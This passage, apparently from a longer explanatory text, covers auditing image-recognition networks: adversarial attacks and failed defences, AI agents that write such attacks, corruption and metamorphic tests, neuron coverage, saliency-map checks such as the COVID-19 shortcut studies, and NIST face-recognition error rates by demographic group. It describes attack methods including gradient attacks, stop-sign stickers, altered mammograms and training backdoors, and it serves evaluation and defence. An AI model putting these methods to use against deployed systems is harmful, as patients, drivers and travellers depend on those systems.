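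Nobody can try every x′, so a program climbs towards the worst one. It uses a loss function L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets more wrong. With white-box access, the program can calculate the gradient of L, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter value would raise or lower the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain the standard method, projected gradient descent, which repeats one step up to a thousand times or so:

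new x′ = Proj(x′ + α × sign(gradient of L at x′))

The program changes each pixel's value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is then more than ε from the original, Proj moves it back to exactly ε away.

A simplified network shows why an attack does so much more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one, meaning the difference between their scores, is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the lead shrinks by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε. If every pixel moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by only √10,000 × 0.01 × ε = ε. With ε = 8/255, the attack reduces the lead by 3.1, while the noise typically changes it by about 0.03. An image with a lead of 2 would therefore pass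 practically any number of random tests at this limit and still be misclassified under the attack.

### When the search finds nothing

One failure refutes a claim of robustness, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the claim, because a different program or different settings might find one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a developer would have to show that no attack works.

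Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The true worst-case accuracy on those pictures can be lower, because a better attack might cause more errors, but it can't be higher. A verifier can underestimate the true figure, because it may fail to prove that a robust picture is robust. An auditor who uses both can therefore place the true figure between two bounds.

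*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that an attack can fail for a trivial reason. One network was so confident in its answers that the computer rounded almost the whole gradient to zero, which left the attack without a direction to follow. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made the attack work much better.

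Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs of a weak search. For example, random sampling may find failures that the gradient search missed, or an attack may still fail on some pictures when it is allowed to change them without limit. Testers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that the search was good enough. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case.

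Errors in a simulated attack can make a network look less robust than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) defends a method whose robust accuracy had reportedly fallen to almost zero under attack. The attack had changed the pictures by much more than the stated limit, and accuracy was above 20% when the changes stayed within it. Even some permitted changes made a picture of a house look like a road to most people, so the network's new answer was arguably right. An auditor should therefore measure the changes and look at the altered pictures before recording a failure.

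### Defences that did not last

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers repeatedly broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, for instance by transforming the picture at random or adding a processing step that has no usable gradient. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random transformations, or replaced the added step with a smooth approximation. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%. The better of the two other defences was still 47% accurate under attack. It used adversarial training,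 in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures.

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences were testing them with attacks adapted to them, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the defences they selected, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues evaluated defences that adjust themselves to each input during use (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, 2022). None was significantly better than an ordinary fixed defence, and some made the network weaker.

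Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later turned out to be ineffective.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adapted attacks, because each defence needed its own. AI agents have since begun to write such attacks. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences after receiving the paper and code for each. In the final version, a group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a second set that experts had rewritten as exercises. Newer models can presumably break more, so an audit's attack results will probably go out of date sooner.

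### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist small changes, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adapted attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the study's figures for the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

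| Pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

At 8/255, an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 network fail on about a quarter of the pictures. An ordinary network often does no better than guessing under such an attack, so adversarial training helps a great deal. But it also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The gap in the table is 4 to 21 percentage points, part of which comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points.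 A hospital that accepted such a loss to guard against attacks would miss more cancers or recall more healthy women every day, even if no attack ever came.

The newest networks in the ranking date from 2024, so unlisted ones may be better. Each figure also covers only one kind of change. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training has held up against adapted attacks, but the protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack. A network that tolerates a slight change to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign.

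### Fog, blur and changed inputs

Most disturbances occur without an attacker. Testers usually simulate them by applying a fixed set of image filters to labelled pictures. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, has 15 kinds of disturbance, such as fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. This gives 75 altered versions of every picture, and the tester calculates the network's accuracy for each kind and strength.

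The average error over all 75 ImageNet-C corruptions helps rank networks, but it gives snow and sensor noise equal weight, so it does not estimate the error rate in any particular place. An auditor of a pedestrian detector needs the separate results, such as the miss rate in fog of a given density, and must also find out how often such fog occurs. Filters can also be unrealistic. The RobustBench maintainers have added ImageNet-3DCC, which has more realistic disturbances, partly because developers may have fitted their networks to ImageNet-C. In medicine, a tester can imitate another scanner by changing contrast, sharpness and noise, but recordings of the same test object on several real scanners are better evidence.

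These tests all need pictures with known labels, but a metamorphic test needs only a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. If a tester mirrors a picture of an empty road, the steering angle should keep its size and change direction. If the tester swaps the two pictures in a face comparison, the similarity score should stay the same. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied such rules to three networks that steer a car. The steering angle should stay roughly the same when rain, fog or blur is added to a road picture, but *DeepTest* found thousands of violations.

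With a rule for how a network's output should change when its input is altered, testers can use any amount of unlabelled data. If the rule is right, each violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The right rule depends on the output. Rain, for example, should hardly change the steering angle, but it should change the speed. A network that passes can still be wrong both times, for example by missing the same tumour in a mammogram and in its mirror image.

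### Neuron coverage

Testers also need to know when to stop. Programmers often measure the share of a program's code that their tests have run, and in 2017 researchers proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, and a network that has reached 100% still has undiscovered failures.

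Later coverage measures divide each neuron's range into sections or look at groups of neurons, but experiments have given little reason to trust them. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested five networks on four image datasets. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, so that near-identical errors would not inflate the count. In sets of natural images, coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found. Earlier studies that reported a correlation had mostly used adversarial examples.

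The variety of the pictures was a better guide to finding faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network to turn each picture into a vector. Their best measure of variety is the squared volume that the vectors span. Two nearly identical pictures give nearly parallel vectors, which span almost no volume. Sets with a larger volume tended to reveal more faults, and the calculation requires no access to the network under test.

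*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) defends coverage by introducing a measure based on how widely the outputs in each layer vary, and reports that it does track the discovery of faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. The measure's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop, and high coverage in an audit report is at most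 evidence of their effort.

### How an attacker changes the guarantee

An error rate measures how often a network fails on inputs that were not chosen to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a border gate falsely matches one stranger in 1,000. An impostor who picks up a random passport has a 0.1% chance of getting through. An impostor with 1,000 stolen passports and a similar face recogniser at home can look for the best match before travelling. If the comparisons are independent and the two recognisers agree, the chance that at least one passport works is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, even though the gate's error rate is still 0.1%.

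Robust accuracy has a similar weakness. If a network withstands the attack on 75% of pictures and the attacker can choose among ten independent ones, the probability that the network withstands the attack on all ten is only 0.75^10, or about 6%. Once someone has found an input that works, others can reuse it.

A guarantee against attack has to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, which security engineers call a threat model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole system works, except for secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system. The weights of a network in 100,000 cars are hard to replace because the whole fleet has to be updated, and anyone can buy a car and try to extract the weights.

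Simulated attacks matter more in some domains than in others. An impostor at a border gate has a clear motive, stands in front of the sensor, and can use a mask or a printed photograph. A gate audit that doesn't include simulated attacks therefore leaves out a main part of the risk.

Anyone can put stickers on a road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a research network misclassified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on commercial cars, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, some worked every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One reason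 is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and a vandal can simply remove the stop sign. For a pedestrian detector, tests in bad weather probably deserve more of the budget than simulated attacks.

A mammogram normally travels from the scanner to the network inside the hospital's computer system, so an attacker has to break into that system or work there. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a second network to alter mammograms and reversed the diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases the attacked network had originally got right. Five radiologists who looked for altered images recognised between 29% and 71% of them, so human review is only a partial safeguard. Possible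 motives include insurance fraud and blackmail, but the same access would let an intruder change the patient's report directly. Protecting the image files is probably more useful here than a network that tolerates pixel changes of up to 8/255.

These attackers all change the input to a finished network, but a backdoor planted during training may escape every test in an audit. Berghoff and colleagues consider such manipulation very hard to find afterwards, so the maker has to prevent it. This means recording where training data and pre-trained networks come from, restricting who can change them, and requiring suppliers to do the same. An auditor who cannot inspect those records should state in the guarantee that it assumes untampered data and honest suppliers.

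## Explanations of a network's decisions

With random samples and simulated attacks, auditors judge a network by its answers. An explanation indicates which parts of the input led to an answer, so an auditor can catch a pneumonia detector that relies on the "portable" label on an X-ray instead of the lungs. Researchers call such an irrelevant but predictive feature a shortcut. Test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy then stays high throughout development and can fall sharply once the network is used elsewhere.

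### How a heat map works

The usual explanation of a network's decision about an image is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For a network that calculates f = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so the map highlights the first.

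The gradient is misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, and the map omits the only pixel that matters. A method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline picture x′, for example a black one, and follows the gradient all the way to the actual picture x:

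contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets full credit for the output.

Grad-CAM, the method medical researchers use most, produces a coarse map of the parts of a picture that affect a network's output. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains a small grid for each learned feature, which records where in the picture that feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its effect on the output, adds the grids up and keeps the positive values. Another method, LIME, covers random patches of the picture and estimates how much each patch matters from the changes in the output.

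### The COVID-19 networks

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned. They were suspicious because the positive and negative training images came from different sources, so a network could succeed just by recognising the source.

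The researchers assembled two datasets. The first imitated the earlier papers, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from one region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in images from a single region.

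A fall in performance can have other causes. Simpler networks showed the same fall, so excessive complexity did not explain it. The label "positive" might also have had different meanings in the two sources, since published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still fell.

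Heat maps then suggested what the shortcuts were. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted image corners, arrows, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test the effect of these letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

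These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the marker changes the output. They also helped reveal that tests at other hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Shortcuts such as the patient's sex or position can work at those hospitals too, so part of the performance that remained there may have had nothing to do with disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

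According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of networks. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where he worked, that such a system might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, but that its problems become clear only over many. DeGrave thought that clinical use of these networks was rare or non-existent.

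Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trained a network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that the detectors do not test for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which provides software for such checks, warns that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

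### Tests of the heat maps

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and recalculated the maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

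Maps made with the plain gradient or Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised layers of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the contributions no longer matched the original map.

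In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. People may find such a map plausible just because they recognise the object in it.

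*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether guided backpropagation passes these tests depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, the method highlighted that object and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects, so an auditor could use them before relying on a pedestrian detector's heat maps.

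Heat maps can also highlight a shortcut that the network barely uses or miss one that it relies on. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that heat maps tend to follow conspicuous features, whether or not these are informative, so a bright marker might light up even if the network made little use of it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to identify sheep by a coloured patch added to the training images. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and a Grad-CAM map of such an image could not show the cause because the patch was absent. The researchers found the cause by tracing the error back to the training images that had influenced it most.

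Hospitals would like to use heat maps for a harder task, which is to recognise a single wrong answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

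E = (share of the heat map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that this region covers)

An evenly spread heat map has an E of 1. If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 93% of the heat map, E is 1.55, which was typical of one convolutional network.

The maps for wrong findings were about as plausible as those for correct ones. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, a random correct finding had a higher E than a random wrong one 48% of the time, no better than chance. The network's confidence, meaning how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting a disease, was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for E and 69% for confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the findings there reduced the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it only to 50%.

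Chapagai and colleagues suggest that this is because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is in the chest just as it is for a correct alarm. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight randomisation test, so a map can depend on what the network has learned and still not reveal the network's mistakes. However, the researchers reduced each map to a single number and did not ask radiologists to read the maps.

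### Whether explanations help people

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong answers. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of these studies, the researchers deliberately chose cases the AI got wrong, and clinicians still went along with it in 86% of them. Most of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

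More trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's success, and any gain in accuracy from the explanation has to be separated from the gain due to the AI's answer. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

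Other kinds of explanation may do better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning with 76 dermatologists. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

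An auditor needs to know how the network behaves, which is a different task from diagnosis. In experiments reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. One group saw heat maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the classifier. This group did worse than people who saw no explanation, so an auditor may be better off with no heat map than with a bad one.

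### Networks small enough to read

Developers can build a network small enough for people to follow, instead of explaining a large one afterwards. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents a controller that keeps a car in its lane with 19 neurons, 32 input features and 253 connections. Its wiring pattern comes from the nervous system of a threadworm. The neurons are more complicated than those in ordinary networks, but there are few enough for an engineer to plot what each one does as the car moves. For a controller of this type, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) identifies a neuron that makes finer steering corrections when the car is to the right of the lane's centre.

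The 32 features come from convolutional layers that process the camera image. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement by one of the institutes involved, reports that the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, most of which are presumably in those layers. The system is small for a driving network, but nobody can interpret it neuron by neuron. If the convolutional layers mistake a line of snow for the kerb, the controller will steer wrongly. An engineer could see from the controller's 19 neurons why it steered that way, but would have to go back to methods such as heat maps to find out why the convolutional layers made the mistake.

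The developers report that the system responds mainly to the kerbside and the horizon, and that it handles noisy images much better than larger networks. This makes the design attractive for a narrow task like lane keeping, which requires only a steering command. But a pedestrian detector has to recognise people in any clothing and posture, and it does most of this in the layers that remain hard to interpret.

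### Plausible reasons as a requirement

An explanation confirmed by an experiment such as the marker swap can prove that a network relies on something it should ignore, but it can't show how often the network is wrong. Between 47% and 64% of the positive findings by Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network were false, depending on the hospital, even though fewer than 3% of its positive findings had a map less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be.

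Some people object that an error rate is not all that matters, because a decision can be right for an unacceptable reason. DeGrave gives the example of a network that infers from an X-ray that the patient is old and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. The inference may be statistically sound, but the doctor expects a finding based on the lungs. A doctor who has already taken age into account would count it twice. Testing the network alone would not reveal this double counting.

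Many clinicians want to see reasons too. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named heat maps and confidence levels as the most important information such a system should display. One said the map made them more confident "because I can see what it saw". That confidence may be misplaced, given the results from Stanford and Hanoi, but it is legitimate for doctors to want reasons they can question.

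In biometrics, a talk summarised by Berghoff and colleagues proposed extending existing audit schemes to check which features a recogniser uses and whether they are plausible, so that the background or image noise does not influence the decision. This matters for a border gate because an impostor can copy a background much more easily than a face.

An auditor can also measure a feature's influence by changing the feature instead of only looking at maps. Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 random pairs of face pictures, replaces the background in each, and finds that the gate's decision never changes. By the rule of three, such replacements would alter fewer than 0.1% of decisions, with 95% confidence. This result bounds the influence of the backgrounds the auditor tried, but the gate's false match rate still needs a separate test.

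## Laboratory evaluations of biometric systems

A laboratory measures how often a face recogniser confuses two people by running it on pictures of people whose identities the laboratory knows. The US standards institute NIST has run such a testing programme since 1999, long before anyone set up comparable independent tests of medical or driving networks. NIST could keep its method when deep neural networks took over face recognition in the mid-2010s because NIST treats every recogniser as a black box.

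### From two pictures to a score

A recogniser finds the face in each picture and aligns it. A deep neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that should change little with lighting, expression or age. Finally, the program compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score. Many recognisers use the cosine of the angle between the templates a and b:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

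For the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers.

The system declares a match if the score reaches the operator's threshold, T. Both error rates depend on it:

FMR(T) = share of pairs of different people that score T or more

FNMR(T) = share of pairs of the same person that score less than T

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR).

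A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm produced it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave them a score of 6,803.72 and another gave 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave 2,521, a score that 48% of pairs of strangers reach. An auditor therefore has to check which version of an algorithm a border gate runs, since test results for a newer version do not apply to an older one.

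ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for biometric performance testing, separates comparison errors from failures to capture a usable image. If a gate's camera fails on 2% of honest travellers and the recogniser wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, the gate turns away 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98% of them. A supplier who reports only the false non-match rate, here 1%, omits about two thirds of these rejections.

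The standard also distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs the algorithm on stored pictures, a scenario evaluation has volunteers use a complete system in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation measures real users on site. Most published error rates come from technology evaluations, which are easy to repeat but don't test the camera or how people behave in front of it.

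### Searching a gallery

A border gate performs verification, in which it compares one traveller with one passport. Police who want to put a name to an unknown face perform identification, in which the system compares one picture with every picture in a gallery. Each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that a search for someone who is not among N people in the gallery still produces a match is

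FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, as long as N × FMR is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, which is the system's false positive identification rate (FPIR). At that rate, 10,000 visitors a day cause five false alarms.

According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the UK's Police National Database contains more than 19 million custody photographs. At the casino's false match rate, every search of it would produce about 19 false matches. A large gallery therefore needs a much higher threshold, which makes searches miss more of the people who are in it. However, Grother reports that the false positive rate of some search algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Because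 algorithms differ in this way, an auditor has to measure the rate on a gallery of realistic size.

Police often set no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the wanted person is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the officer who reviews the list is the only safeguard.

### NIST's evaluations

Developers from any country can send their software to NIST, which runs it free of charge on images that the developers never see. Keeping the images secret makes it much harder to tune an algorithm to the test. NIST publishes the results but does not certify products. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a 2018 search test that used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, a scale far beyond what most auditors could afford.

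Error rates have fallen by about half every two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In March 2026 the best algorithm for comparing two police mugshots missed about one genuine match in 500 at a false match rate of one in a million. The same algorithm missed about one in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures from a self-service kiosk, where people often look down or to the side. By early 2025, the best search algorithm missed one person in 2,000 in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, with false positives in 0.3% of searches. If the formula above applied, that false positive rate would require a false match rate of about two in a billion.

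Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST's verification ranking covered more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, and that an algorithm ranked near the middle missed 1.08% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

An algorithm's rank also depends on the test pictures. The developer ROC came fourth on mugshots in that round, but 14th on one of the tests with faces turned at least 45 degrees to the side. ROC (2024) had complained that most people read NIST's table in its default order, which reflects only one of seven test sets. None of the seven shows which algorithm is best at comparing a selfie with an identity card, a common task for banks. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search benchmark in August 2026, but a buyer still had to check whether the test pictures resembled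 its own. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that NIST had closed its face tests until September 2025 to install new computers and data, so comparisons over time also need care.

### How many people a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is below one in a million, a laboratory needs about 3 million independent comparisons without a false match (the rule of three). A group of n people can form n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so 2,450 volunteers can form 3,000,025. These comparisons are not independent, however, because each volunteer appears in 2,449 of them. The laboratory would have to recruit 6 million people to get 3 million pairs with nobody in common.

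Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a face that the algorithm falsely matches to one stranger in 1,000, and that no other faces cause false matches. The true false match rate is then about two in a million, twice the limit. A laboratory testing 3 million independent pairs would have only a 0.25% chance of seeing no false matches. If it instead tested 2,450 volunteers compared with one another, the chance would be about 11%, mostly because the group might include nobody with such a face. Analysts can allow for part of this by calculating the margin of error from the variation between people instead of between comparisons, but they still learn nothing about kinds of faces that are missing from the group.

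About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, but two people picked at random are almost never twins. A false match rate measured on random pairs therefore does not reflect the risk that one twin can use the other's passport.

### Differences between groups

In 2019 NIST found that most face recognition algorithms made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. Grother reports that false match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the very young and the old. These rates varied widely between algorithms, and some algorithms developed in China had low rates on Chinese faces.

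False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the current method, which compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 results and found that the most accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best algorithms, the average rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

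False non-match rates vary much less between groups than false match rates do, and the differences usually come from the photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin, or point at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better equipment can fix these problems, but false match rates differ between groups even when the portraits are excellent, partly because developers trained the networks on too few faces from some groups.

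The exact ratios are uncertain because narrow groups contain fewer people, cameras differ between countries, and a wrong name on a visa photograph counts as a false match. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that he sees a ratio of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice, but that figure is unpublished, and anyone relying on it would need to see the data. Some developers, including Toshiba, IDEMIA and ROC, have narrowed the gaps in successive versions, while SenseTime's gaps have widened.

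In a search, the harm also depends on who is in the gallery. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with a rate of one in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, and false matches occur only within groups, the smaller group has about 200 false matches and the larger one has eight.

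### The test of the UK police system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and added their portraits to a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

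Without a threshold, the correct person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
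| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

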